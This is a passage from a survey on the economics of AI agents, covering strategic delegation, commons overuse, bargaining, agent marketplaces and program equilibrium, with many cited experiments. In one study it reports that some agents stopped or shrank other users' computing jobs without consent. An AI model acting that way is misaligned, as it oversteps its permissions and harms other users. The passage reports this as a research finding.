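| **Report true value** | 16, 16 | 9, 18 |
| **Add 3** | 18, 9 | 10, 10 |

The agents' own scores would not show the loss. Calculated with the inflated values, each agent's score rises from 16 to 5 × (15 − 10) = 25, while its principal's earnings fall from 16 to 10. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) defines two games over the same actions, one with the agents' payoffs and one with the principals', and measures the loss in the principals' game. Here the principals earn 20 in total, 16 less than the best possible 36.

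Economists call this strategic delegation. Hadfield and Koh trace it to Thomas Schelling, who noted in 1960 that a negotiator can gain an advantage by sending somebody with different incentives, typically somebody less desperate for a deal. *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) analyzes two firms whose owners care only about profit but can pay their managers for a mixture of profit and sales. A manager paid partly for sales acts as if production costs were lower. If a unit costs 6 and the contract puts equal weight on profit and sales, the manager treats the cost as 3, which is the same distortion as adding 3 to the value of each unit. When firms compete by choosing quantities, both owners reward sales, and both firms produce too much and earn less.

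The instruction works only because the other agent draws less in response. If the second agent did not know about the instruction and kept drawing 4, the first would draw 5.5 and its principal would earn 13.75, less than the original 16. Fershtman and Judd therefore assume that each manager knows the other's contract, and they point out that every owner would want its contract to be known.

*How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) shows that software agents can learn to respond to each other's instructions without those instructions being disclosed. Each user reports a production cost to an agent, and the agents then play many rounds using algorithms that do about as well in the long run as the best fixed action. Each agent adapts to what the other does, and over time they reach the equilibrium of the game with the reported costs. One of the paper's examples is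 the pool game with two agents and all quantities divided by 24. In the pool's units, if only one user distorts the reported cost, the best distortion is exactly 3. If both users choose freely, each settles on a distortion of 2.4 and earns 11.52.

The toll also has to be higher if principals can distort their agents' values. A toll of 3 then leaves two agents drawing 7.2 units, and the operator has to charge 4.5 to bring the total down to 6.

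Strategic delegation is easier with software in one respect, because a developer can choose an AI agent's preferences quite flexibly, as Hadfield and Koh note, while an owner can't freely choose a human manager's. They describe a "preference selection game", in which people choose their agents' rewards before the agents bargain, and warn of a race to the bottom that destroys the surplus. However, a principal can also withdraw an instruction to a software agent in seconds. Once the second agent has backed off to 3, the first principal would earn 20.25 by secretly removing the bonus, and a rival that expects this has less reason to back off. Fershtman and Judd could assume long-lasting contracts, but with software the commitment has to come from repeated play or from code that the other side can inspect, which a later section discusses.

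Whether principals race to the bottom depends on how the other agent responds. In the pool, a more aggressive agent makes the other one draw less, so each principal wants an aggressive agent. But Fershtman and Judd find that when firms set prices instead of quantities, owners discourage sales so that their managers charge more and rivals do the same. This benefits the firms at their customers' expense. Kolumbus and Nisan also give an example in which both users misreport and both end up better off than if they had been honest.

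The evidence is mixed on whether people would use such instructions. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites experiments in which people bargained more fairly through agents they had programmed than in person, but also work in which delegation led to more selfishness and cheating. A platform can at least estimate how much a principal could gain by misreporting its preferences to its own AI proxy, as *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) does for commercial language models.

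### Do language models overuse a pool?

The overuse model describes people fairly well when they cannot talk to each other. Economists have tested it in the laboratory since at least the 1980s (Walker, Ostrom and Gardner, 1989). *Appropriate from a Common Pool Resource* (Mestelman, 2014) reports an experiment with twelve participants in which total use converged to the Nash equilibrium without communication. Communication raised the returns, even when the participants' promises were not binding.

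The wording of a prompt can affect a language model's choices more than the payoffs do. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, gave seven models a one-shot game of the same form as the pool. Four players each extract between 0 and 30 points, and each point is worth 2.3 − 0.025X, where X is the total extracted. The equilibrium is 18.4 points each and the optimum is 11.5. The researchers added a pre-filled amount to the prompt and varied the sentence that presented it. When the amount was 18, Llama 3.3 chose it with a probability of 99 per cent if the prompt described it as pre-selected but changeable, and zero if the prompt invited the model to "select whatever number you prefer". After a similar rewording, GPT-5.4's probability of extracting 26, which is above both the equilibrium and the optimum, rose from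 27 to 88 per cent.

The models had to answer without reasoning first, so the results may not generalize well to agents that work through the payoffs. They are still some evidence that an operator could suggest the optimal amount instead of charging a toll. But the effect of suggesting 11 varied widely between models, and the permissive wording weakened that suggestion as much as the harmful ones.

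Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found clear overuse of a shared resource that regenerates. Four copies of one model, either GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3, each managed a household's electricity and could draw on a shared reserve at night. The researchers told each agent to keep its own supply running and gave it no way to communicate. When the reserve could replace what the households needed, all three models preserved it. When demand was 20 per cent above the fastest possible rate of replacement, the agents' early requests averaged 1.21 times that rate. The reserve fell below its most productive level within five to seven rounds, and the agents then had less energy.

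Selfishness alone doesn't explain this result. In a regenerating pool, an agent that draws too much also reduces its own future supply, so its private marginal cost is higher than in a one-shot game. The researchers calculated that selfish agents would sustain the reserve if they valued each round's service at 95 per cent of the previous round's. The models behaved more like selfish agents that valued future service much less. Related simulations of fishing and grazing appear in a later section.

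### Agents for different users

The agents in that experiment all had the same role. In *Worse Together*, introduced in the first section, Paliskara and colleagues gave agents different users with different needs. They wrote 77 scenarios in four settings: researchers sharing an overnight computing budget, programmers sharing a queue for code changes, patients sharing a clinic's calendar, and groups sharing a food order or a booking. In each setting they compared a coordinator, a single agent serving all users, with teams in which each user had a separate agent. Only some teams could exchange messages. The researchers tested up to five models per setting (Anthropic's Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 sol and GPT-5.6 terra, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-max), usually with 20 runs of each scenario.

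The table shows results for the two Claude models when teams could exchange messages. For the budget and the code queue, the figures are percentages of the best achievable value. For the clinic, they are the percentage of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient losing theirs.

| Setting | Opus 5 team | Opus 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
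| **Computing budget** | 30 | 64 | 12 | 32 |
| **Clinic** | 71 | 84 | 65 | 74 |
| **Code queue** | 81 | 92 | 78 | 93 |

Without messages, the teams sharing the computing budget reached only 7 and 2 per cent. In the fourth setting, one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish, and coordinators fulfilled it about twice as often as teams that could exchange messages. The Opus 5 coordinator had no rival for the computing budget and still lost 36 per cent of the value, so roughly half of the team's 70-point shortfall would probably remain without any conflict between agents.

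Larger teams also scored lower on the computing budget. The overuse model predicts a decline too. By the formula above, 4, 8 and 16 agents would obtain 64, 40 and 22 per cent of a pool's best value. But in the model every agent takes too much, whereas in these teams many agents never acted. As the teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent for Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 25 per cent for GPT-5.6-sol.

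Inaction was harmful because the jobs started automatically. In one scenario that the paper prints in full, four users' jobs need 288 million tokens and the budget is 100 million. Each user's jobs need about fifteen hours, but at the planned rates the budget would run out after about five with nothing finished, so somebody has to cancel or pause jobs early. A selfish agent would have a reason to do so, since any agent can cancel any job and its own user gets nothing if all the jobs keep running.

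The GPT and Qwen agents sometimes did this, stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Another model judged consent, and the researchers did not check its judgments against human ones. Runs with such interference usually had higher total scores than runs of the same scenario without it, whereas in the pool the group does worse when agents are more aggressive.

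The agents also set priorities badly. In the code queue, teams merged the more valuable change first in 19 to 49 per cent of pairs, compared with 97 to 100 per cent for the coordinator. In the clinic, the calendar was full, so an urgent patient could be seen only if an agent moved a routine appointment. Opus 5's agents often booked the urgent patient for a later day instead. They seem to have given too much weight to the inconvenience to the other patient, whereas an agent in the overuse model gives no weight to the costs it imposes on others. The problem with the group orders was timing. Almost every request reached the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent had committed before the message entered its context.

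Different failures needed different remedies. For the computing budget, adding a team lead with no jobs of its own raised the scores of both Claude models at every team size. A lead told to rank jobs strictly by value outperformed the coordinator in teams of four and eight, but the comparison favours the lead, which was told to put tokens where they did the most good and not to aim for equal shares, while the coordinator was told only to do its best for everyone. In the clinic, instructions to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from other callers raised Opus 5's success rate from 71 to 95 per cent. For the group orders, appointing a lead hardly helped. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages turned 73 per cent of Opus 5's failed runs into successes, compared with 46 per cent when the runs were just repeated.

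A toll on tokens would probably not have helped the computing teams much, since an agent that never acts will not respond to a price. The idle agents look more like people who each assume somebody else will deal with a problem (see the section on how language models play).

### Agents that all choose the same server

An experiment run in October 2026 isolates another cause of waste. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave 16 agents one job each and a choice between two servers. Server A had failed and recovered, but an outdated status report still listed it as down. In the main test, nine jobs remained with one round left. A could complete six jobs and B two, so the group could finish eight, for example by sending seven requests to A and two to B. Each agent saw a record showing that A had just completed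 a job.

GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 sent all or nearly all of their requests to A, so about six jobs got done and B stood idle or nearly idle. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite sent too many requests to B and averaged 4.88 completed jobs. If each agent had instead chosen A independently with 74 per cent probability, the group would have completed 7.40 jobs on average.

The agents' choices were bad even for the agents themselves. When eight others choose A, a ninth agent has a six in nine chance of success there but is certain to succeed at B. Its request adds nothing to the group's total at A, which is already full, but adds one job at B. Choosing B is therefore better for both the agent and the group, so crowding onto A is not an equilibrium.

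The agents crowded together because all nine were copies of one model with identical prompts, so they chose with identical probabilities. When one option's probability is close to one, nearly all of them choose it. People facing the same choice usually differ in what they know and how they think, which spreads them out somewhat. Telling Luna and Haiku how many agents were competing did not reduce the crowding overall.

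Random numbers helped some of the models. Ezaki and colleagues put a number in each agent's prompt without saying what it was for. When the nine agents in a group had different numbers, Sol's average rose from 6.00 to 7.25 completed jobs and Gemini's from 5.04 to 7.25. When all nine had the same number, Sol averaged 5.12 and Gemini 5.50. Across all groups, the two versions used the same prompts and the models chose A almost equally often, so the improvement came entirely from differences within each group. Luna barely responded to the numbers. Haiku chose A every time regardless of its number, but it did spread its requests when an explicit rule assigned low numbers to B and the rest to A.

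A toll could correct only a small part of this waste. If the agents knew the capacities and the number of competitors, and all randomised in the same way, in equilibrium each would choose A with a probability of 81 per cent and the group would complete 7.29 jobs on average. They would be using A slightly too much, as the overuse model predicts, and a toll on A could lower the probability to 74 per cent and raise the average to 7.40. A higher toll could send all nine copies to B, which can complete only two jobs. To complete eight jobs reliably in a single round, the agents must be given different roles.

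## What changes when bargaining, copying and computing become cheap

The tolls in the previous section need an operator to set them, but sometimes the parties can make a deal instead. Suppose a data centre's cooling fans disturb the recording studio next door. Running them at night is worth 6 to the data centre and costs the studio 10, so stopping them would bring a net gain of 4. If the data centre has the right to make noise, the studio can pay it 8 to stop, and both end up 2 better off. If the studio has a right to quiet, the noise stops because the data centre would have to pay at least 10 for permission to run fans that are worth only 6 to it. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that when bargaining is free, the parties reach the efficient outcome whoever holds the right, and the right determines only who pays.

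But finding a partner, agreeing terms, and checking and enforcing the deal all have costs. If these transaction costs total 5, a deal worth 4 is not worth making, and the noise continues if the data centre holds the right. Transaction costs can also grow faster than the gains as more parties join. In the previous section's pool, two agents that agree to draw 3 units each instead of 4 raise the total value from 32 to 36, a gain of 4. With eleven agents, the gain is 25, but there are 55 pairs. If every pair has to negotiate at a cost of 0.5, the talks cost 27.5 and the deal fails. At 0.05 per negotiation, they cost only 2.75.

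### The case for cheap bargaining

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity*, argue that AI agents could lower the cost of using markets. People now do most of the work of learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and monitoring compliance, and software could do much of it at a very low marginal cost. Agents are limited mainly by computing power, rather than by the time pressure people face, so they can run many negotiations at once and start them more than a year ahead. Coase explained in 1937 that firms exist partly because using markets is costly. Shahidi and colleagues infer that cheaper markets will change what firms make themselves and what they buy.

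They expect agents to catch on first where people already pay human intermediaries, such as in housing and recruitment. In a published comment, *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place*, Rothschild accepts this for the early stages but suggests that later gains may come from large numbers of tiny trades. A program might pay a fraction of a cent for a piece of data, a purchase too small to be worth a person's time to approve. Rothschild also warns that platforms can keep communication costs high by restricting which agents may talk to one another. A platform that profits from standing between buyers and sellers has a reason to do this, so transaction costs depend partly on business decisions.

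Easier search may also help less than expected. Shahidi and colleagues note that many economists expected the internet to end price differences between sellers, but those differences largely persisted. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Annie Liang in which an AI copy of a person searches an unlimited pool of candidates for a match, but represents the person with small errors. In the model, if people differ in enough respects, a person does better by meeting just two candidates than by relying on the copy.

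### Why free bargaining can still fail

When a deal involves more than two parties, one of them may gain by staying out. In the five-agent pool, each agent earns 4 without a deal and 7.2 if all five agree to maximize their total. If only four agree and act as one, the pool in effect has two players again, who earn 16 each. The four split their 16 and get 4 apiece, the same as without a deal, while the fifth keeps 16 for itself. Each principal would therefore like its own agent to be the one that refuses, however easy the talks are.

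Two parties can fail as well if neither knows what the deal is worth to the other. Suppose a seller values an item at *s* and a buyer values it at *b*. Each value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and each party knows only its own. In a double auction, both submit sealed bids. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed this game in 1983. In one equilibrium, the bids are

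buyer: 2*b*/3 + 1/12, seller: 2*s*/3 + 1/4.

The seller's bids are then spread evenly between 1/4 and 11/12. If the buyer raises its bid *p* slightly, it wins a few more trades, each worth *b* − *p*. It also pays half of the increase in every trade it would have made anyway, and the chance of such a trade is proportional to *p* − 1/4. The gain and the loss balance when *b* − *p* = (*p* − 1/4)/2, which gives the buyer's formula. The seller's formula can be derived in the same way.

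The buyer's bid reaches the seller's only if *b* − *s* is at least 1/4. For example, a buyer with a value of 0.6 bids 0.48 and a seller with a value of 0.4 asks 0.52, so they miss a gain of 0.2. Trade would benefit both parties half of the time, but it happens only 28 per cent of the time. The missed trades are the least valuable ones, so the auction still achieves about 84 per cent of the possible gains (an average of 9/64, compared with 1/6 if every worthwhile trade took place).

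Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no other set of rules does better in this example. Their general theorem concerns four properties that one would want a mechanism for trade to have:

- The parties trade whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller.
- Each party does best, on average, by reporting its value honestly.
- Neither party expects to lose by taking part.
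- The mechanism needs no outside money on average.

In general, no mechanism has all four properties. In the example, one way to complete every worthwhile trade and give neither side a reason to lie is to charge the buyer *s* and pay the seller *b*, since neither can then get a better price by lying. The organiser loses *b* − *s* on each trade. Its average loss is 1/6, which is the entire average gain from trade. Any mechanism that completes all these trades and gives neither side a reason to lie must lose at least this much on average, unless some buyers or sellers expect to lose by taking part.

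Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) show in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that the best feasible mechanism secures at least half of the possible gains from trade, for any distributions of the buyer's and seller's values, as long as the values are independent. In some cases it secures hardly more than half. Researchers had previously known only that the worst case lay between 32 and 74 per cent.

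The theorem covers every procedure, even one that lets two agents exchange unlimited free messages. The loss comes from what each side can hide, so easier communication does not remove it. The theorem would not apply to an agent that could prove its value, and software may be able to do this by letting others inspect its code (see the next section).

### How language models bargain

Language models also miss gains from trade when they negotiate with each other. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations between five models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A mutually beneficial price existed in two thirds of the cases, and even the strongest models missed some of these deals. The experiment does not distinguish losses that private information makes unavoidable from losses caused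 by mistakes. The best model bargained hard, opening far from its limit and conceding gradually, yet it had both the largest share of the gains and the highest deal rate.

Training smaller models to bargain did create a conflict between the two goals. Versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 trained on examples of successful bargaining roughly doubled their share of the gains but closed fewer deals. Reinforcement learning then restored the deal rate but reversed part of the increase in share. So a principal that trains its agent to hold out for better terms may gain while the two sides together lose, as with the distorted instructions in the previous section.

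In theory, private information matters less when many traders compete, because rivals limit what anyone can gain by misstating a value. Vernon Smith showed in 1962 that even small groups of people trading in a laboratory get close to the efficient outcome. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak et al., 2026) repeated the experiment with 11 buyers and 11 sellers, all running on the same model. Each trader knew only its own price limit and could accept the best standing offer or improve on it. The efficient outcome would be six trades at around 2 dollars.

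Markets of GPT-5.4 agents averaged between 2.2 and 3.8 trades per round and realised 36 to 67 per cent of the possible gains. Markets of the smaller GPT-5.4 mini realised 79 to 91 per cent, but in the last round their prices still varied about three times as much as those of Smith's human traders. Most GPT-5.4 agents improved their offers by one cent at a time and waited for the gap between buyers and sellers to close. Closing a gap of 1 dollar takes 100 such steps, and each round ended after 300 turns. The agents paid nothing to send a message, so they had little reason to take larger steps. A small fee per offer or a minimum improvement of ten cents might have produced more trades, but the researchers did not test either.

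### When one more message or identity costs nothing

Cheap messages also impose costs on the people who read them. Suppose a job is worth 1,000 dollars more to an applicant than the next best option, and an application has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, so applying is worth 1 dollar. If writing the application takes 5 dollars' worth of time, the applicant doesn't bother. If an agent can write it for a cent, the applicant sends it and gains 99 cents on average, but the employer spends 2 dollars reading it. This is the externality described in the previous section, and a fee of 2 dollars per application would correct it.

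Shahidi and colleagues expect such congestion in hiring and on social media, and predict that platforms will start to charge for posts. Cloudflare, which manages website traffic, already lets site owners charge AI agents for each visit. The effort a task takes can also convey information. An employer can infer an applicant's interest from a carefully written letter, but not from one that an agent has sent to a thousand firms.

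New identities are a harder problem, because a bad reputation deters cheating only if the cheater can't escape it. Suppose a seller can gain 5 by cheating a buyer and then loses its account. If a new account is free and buyers treat newcomers like everyone else, the seller gains 5 each time it cheats. To deter cheating, starting again has to cost the seller more than 5, either through a fee or through worse terms for newcomers, such as 6 less on their first sale. Honest newcomers pay this too, even if nobody ever cheats.

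A platform avoids the dilemma if it can tie each account to one person, so that a ban lasts. Shahidi and colleagues mention a scheme that identifies people by scanning the iris, but it would need mass adoption to work. For AI agents, the identity must belong to the principal, since anyone can copy or rename the software.

### Experiments with markets of AI agents

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents benefit when searching takes little effort. Its simulated market had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all represented by language models. Each customer's agent had to find a business that offered certain items and amenities at a low price. When given the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible outcome for customers. But when agents searched for themselves, increasing the number of results from 3 to 100 reduced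 customers' gains by 4 per cent for GPT-4o, 44 per cent for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see.

The agents also accepted the first offer they received in 60 to 100 per cent of cases. Bansal and colleagues conclude that businesses would gain more from answering quickly than from improving quality or price. This may overstate the harm, because the businesses were identical in a companion test of the order of search results, and if they were also identical here, the customer lost nothing by taking the first offer. The models are more than a year old, and the experiment did not compare them with human shoppers. Rothschild, who also worked on *Magentic Marketplace*, argues in the comment on Shahidi and colleagues that researchers too often judge agents against an ideal instead of against people.

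*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) compares AI agents with people in markets where experts know better than their customers what service is needed. A larger share of the AI agents took part than of the people in a similar experiment, but the agents' trade was concentrated on far fewer experts.

Agents have also traded real goods on people's behalf. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees told the company's Claude model what they wanted to buy and sell, and each received a budget of 100 dollars. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), their agents then negotiated for a week without human intervention and made 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars. That figure is the total of the prices paid, and how much the participants gained is unknown. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Still, the average deal was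 worth only about 22 dollars, and people often don't bother to make trades that small. Of those asked, 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service.

Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, and in two of the runs it randomly gave some participants the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.5. Opus completed about two more deals per person. For the same item, it earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. Participants did not notice the difference, and they rated deals by the two models as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results, which could easily be chance. Instructions to bargain hard had no significant effect on prices. The price advantage comes at the other side's expense, so it would cancel out if everybody had the stronger model, but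 the extra deals might remain. The participants were colleagues in a friendly setting, and strangers' agents may behave worse. This would not show up in prices, so *BazaarBench* (2026) also checks trading agents' claims against records of who owns an item, its condition and what the agent has already promised.

*Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) studied a market in which 25 agents hired one another for coding, data and document tasks. Trade let agents with different skills specialise, and each completed task produced 1.58 times as much value, net of computing costs, as when agents did their own tasks. Buyers had to pay at least half of the agreed price and could decide whether to pay the rest. A selfish buyer in a single deal would always have paid only half, but these buyers underpaid for only 14 per cent of adequate work, perhaps because sellers could see their payment history. When the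 researchers replaced agents six times as fast, quality and wealth fell. When they revealed which model each agent ran on, agents traded mostly with others on the same model, and results did not improve.

Trading in this market also had a cost. An agent spent tokens on bidding, choosing a partner and judging the work, and it spent about as many on a small contract as on a large one. If each task yields a profit of 4 before this cost, and arranging a contract costs 10 in tokens, a contract for one task loses 6 while a contract for ten earns 30. Liu, Shang and Jin found that single-task contracts were not viable, so they bundled ten tasks into each contract. Rothschild's fraction-of-a-cent trades face the same obstacle, because agents replace the cost of human time with a cost of computation, which a trade must still cover.

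### Games in which thinking costs something

Standard game theory treats computation as free. *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) gives an example in which a player is asked whether a large odd number is prime. A correct answer earns 2 dollars, a wrong answer loses 1,000 dollars, and declining to answer earns 1 dollar. In standard theory, the player always works out the answer, but if the calculation costs more than 1 dollar, declining is better.

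Economists have modelled limits on players' computation in two main ways. In 1985, Abraham Neyman restricted players to finite automata, simple machines with a fixed number of internal states, which serve as memory. In 1986, Ariel Rubinstein let players choose automata of any size but penalised them for each state. Halpern and Pass generalise the second approach to any computer program and let the penalty depend on running time, memory or program length.

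Familiar results can then fail. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random. Always playing the best move against the opponent's strategy does at least as well as randomising, so a player who is penalised for randomising does better not to. But if neither player randomises, at least one can gain by switching moves, so the game has no equilibrium.

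The most important application is a Prisoner's Dilemma of known length. Suppose two players play the game from the first section 100 times. If both cooperate until the other defects, and then defect for good, each earns 200. But a player that defects only in the last round gets 3 there instead of 2, and the other has no round left in which to retaliate. If both players expect defection in round 100, cooperating in round 99 can't prevent it, so they defect there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so they defect from the start and each earns 100.

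To defect only in the last round, however, a player must know which round it is. If counting the rounds lowers a player's payoff by more than 1 point, the extra point from defecting is not worth it, and both players do better to keep cooperating. In Neyman's version, an automaton needs 100 states to cooperate 99 times and then defect, so players with fewer states cannot do it. Halpern and Pass suggest that people often cooperate in such games because this kind of computation takes effort.

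The result depends on which computation lowers a player's utility. If every state in a strategy lowers it, as in Rubinstein's model, then keeping the threat to retaliate does too. Against a partner that cooperates throughout, a player can do better by dropping the threat and always cooperating. Its partner can then defect without punishment, so cooperation is no longer an equilibrium.

### Does cheaper computation erode cooperation?

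A current AI agent can count the rounds using a few tokens. If counting did not reduce a player's payoff, the argument from the last round would apply in full, but even a small reduction changes the analysis. Suppose counting reduces a player's payoff by 0.9 points, slightly less than the gain from defecting in the last round, and players follow three strategies in the proportions below. The table gives each strategy's result relative to the 200 points from cooperating throughout.

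| Strategy | Share of players | Against a player that doesn't count | Against a last-round defector | Against a last-two-rounds defector | Average after counting costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Doesn't count** | 50% | 0 | −2 | −3 | −1.1 |
| **Defects in the last round** | 40% | +1 | −1 | −3 | −1.1 |
| **Defects in the last two rounds** | 10% | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1.1 |

All three do equally well, and starting to defect earlier would be worse, so this is an equilibrium. Each player averages 198.9. If counting costs only 0.1, a similar equilibrium exists in which nobody defects before the last eight rounds and the average is 193.5. Each time the cost halves, defection becomes possible about two rounds earlier, so in a long game cooperation declines slowly as the cost falls. But mutual defection from the start is also an equilibrium, whatever the cost of counting, and the model doesn't determine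 which equilibrium the players reach.

Suppose that in the double auction, bidding one's true value is free but working out a better bid costs something. Against an honest seller, a buyer with value *b* earns *b*²/4 on average by bidding honestly and *b*²/3 by bidding two thirds of its value, a difference of at most 1/12. If the calculation costs more than that, both sides bid honestly and every worthwhile trade takes place, but if it is free, each side tries to gain at the other's expense and they again get 84 per cent of the possible gains.

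Experiments give only weak evidence that more capable models cooperate less. GPT-5.4 traded less efficiently than its smaller version, but Struski and colleagues did not design their test to isolate the effect of size. In *Project Deal*, the stronger model closed more deals. Cheaper computation can also support cooperation by making it easier for buyers to check what they received. In *Diagon*, payments for mediocre work were only weakly related to its quality. A buyer that could judge such work cheaply would be less likely to withhold payment by mistake.

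## Players that can read, simulate or copy one another

In the games so far, each player could only guess what the others would do. People usually have to guess because they can't inspect one another's reasoning. But a principal can publish its software agent's code, a rival can run that code to see what it does, and two principals can deploy identical copies of one agent. Each of these can lead to cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once.

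### Programs that read each other's code

Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of two charitable funds, each with 10,000 dollars left to spend. Both value a dollar spent on fighting global warming at 2, and each values a dollar spent on cleaning up its own town at 3. If both spend the money on the climate, each gets 40,000 in value. If both clean up their towns, each gets 30,000. If only one spends its money on the climate, it gets 20,000 and the other gets 50,000. Dividing these values by 10,000 and subtracting 2 gives the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma in the first section, so both funds clean up their own towns.

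Suppose that AI systems manage the funds and donors insist on seeing the code. Each fund now submits a program, which receives the other fund's program as input and then chooses an action. A Nash equilibrium of this new game is a program equilibrium. The simplest cooperative one uses a program with two rules:

- If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate.
- Otherwise, defect.

Two copies of this program cooperate, and each fund gets 2. If one fund submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the deviating fund gets at most 1. Neither fund gains by changing only its own program, so cooperation is an equilibrium even though the funds play only once.

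Several researchers had this idea independently. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit Howard with introducing it in 1988 and Moshe Tennenholtz with formalising it in 2004, while Conitzer and Oesterheld also cite a 1984 paper by McAfee. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can support any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimise its payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can always secure 1. The programs could therefore require one fund to cooperate always and the other only 60 per cent of the time, which gives them 1.2 and 2.4. The first fund would accept this because any other program would get it at most 1. Readable code therefore makes fair cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, since this unequal arrangement and mutual defection are both equilibria too.

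The equilibrium between exact copies is also fragile. In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld points out that an extra space in one program would break it, as would writing the same rule as "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate". Funds with different causes would need different code anyway. Looser checks of the text are easy to fool. As Oesterheld remembers it, many programs in an early tournament looked for particular words in the opponent's code, and the winner contained such words but defected.

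### Cooperating by simulation

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes εGroundedFairBot, a program that responds to what the opponent's program does, regardless of how it is written. It cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the opponent's program playing against εGroundedFairBot and copies the opponent's move. This resembles tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

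Two such programs would simulate each other forever without the random element, which gives each call a probability ε of ending the chain. If N is the average number of calls in a chain, then N = 1 + (1 − ε)N, because the first call always happens and leads to another chain with probability 1 − ε. This gives N = 1/ε, or 100 calls when ε is 1 per cent. The last copy in the chain cooperates and each copy before it does the same, so both players cooperate with certainty.

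To see why this is an equilibrium, suppose that the opponent cooperates with probability *q*. εGroundedFairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*q*. In the Prisoner's Dilemma of the first section, a player starts from 1, loses 1 by cooperating and gains 2 if the other cooperates. The opponent's average payoff is therefore

1 − *q* + 2[ε + (1 − ε)*q*] = 1 + 2ε + *q*(1 − 2ε).

If ε is below 1/2, the opponent's expected payoff increases with *q*, so it does best by always cooperating, which earns it 2. Against a program that always defects, εGroundedFairBot earns ε less on average than it would by defecting. A smaller ε limits the damage from hostile programs but makes the simulation longer. At ε = 0.25, the simulation needs only four calls on average, but the average loss against a program that always defects is 0.25.

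With three players, the design can run forever, as *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) explains. Each program has two others to simulate, so a call leads to 2 − 2ε new calls on average. If ε is 1 per cent, the number of calls nearly doubles at each level, and the process has only about a 1 per cent chance of finishing.

Simulating one randomly chosen opponent would keep the process finite, but it may not show whom to punish, because an opponent that defects in the simulation may be punishing a third player for an earlier defection. Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which fixes the depth of the simulation in advance. Each program can then simulate every player at every earlier level and see who defected first. They prove that this method can support essentially all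 the payoffs in Tennenholtz's theorem, and that no simulation-based method can do so without shared random numbers.

### Cooperating by proof

A program can also try to prove that its opponent will cooperate. DupocBot, whose name stands for "defect unless proof of cooperation", searches all proofs up to a certain length for one showing that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) explains that no opponent can exploit DupocBot, because the proof system proves only true statements.

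Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if the limit on proof length is high enough. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, which seems circular, but both find one because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955.

Let C be the sentence "DupocBot cooperates with DupocBot". From the code alone, we can show that if C is provable, C is true, since the program would find the proof and cooperate. Löb's theorem states that whenever a system can prove "if C is provable, then C", it can also prove C. The argument uses a sentence L constructed to mean "if L is provable, then C":

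1. Suppose L is provable. The system can check the proof, so it can also prove that L is provable. Combining this with L gives a proof of C.
2. So if L is provable, C is provable, and by the code C is then true.
3. Step 2 establishes "if L is provable, then C", which is L itself. So L is provable.
4. By step 2, C is true, and the system has proved it.

No step assumes that the programs cooperate. This version of the argument leaves out the limit on proof length, but Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that a similar argument works for proofs of limited length.

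The theorem can also produce mutual defection. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. The statement "CupodBot defects against CupodBot" is self-fulfilling in the same way, so two copies find the proof and defect. Duclaux and colleagues proved, and checked by machine, that when DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates (see the section on checking economic models).

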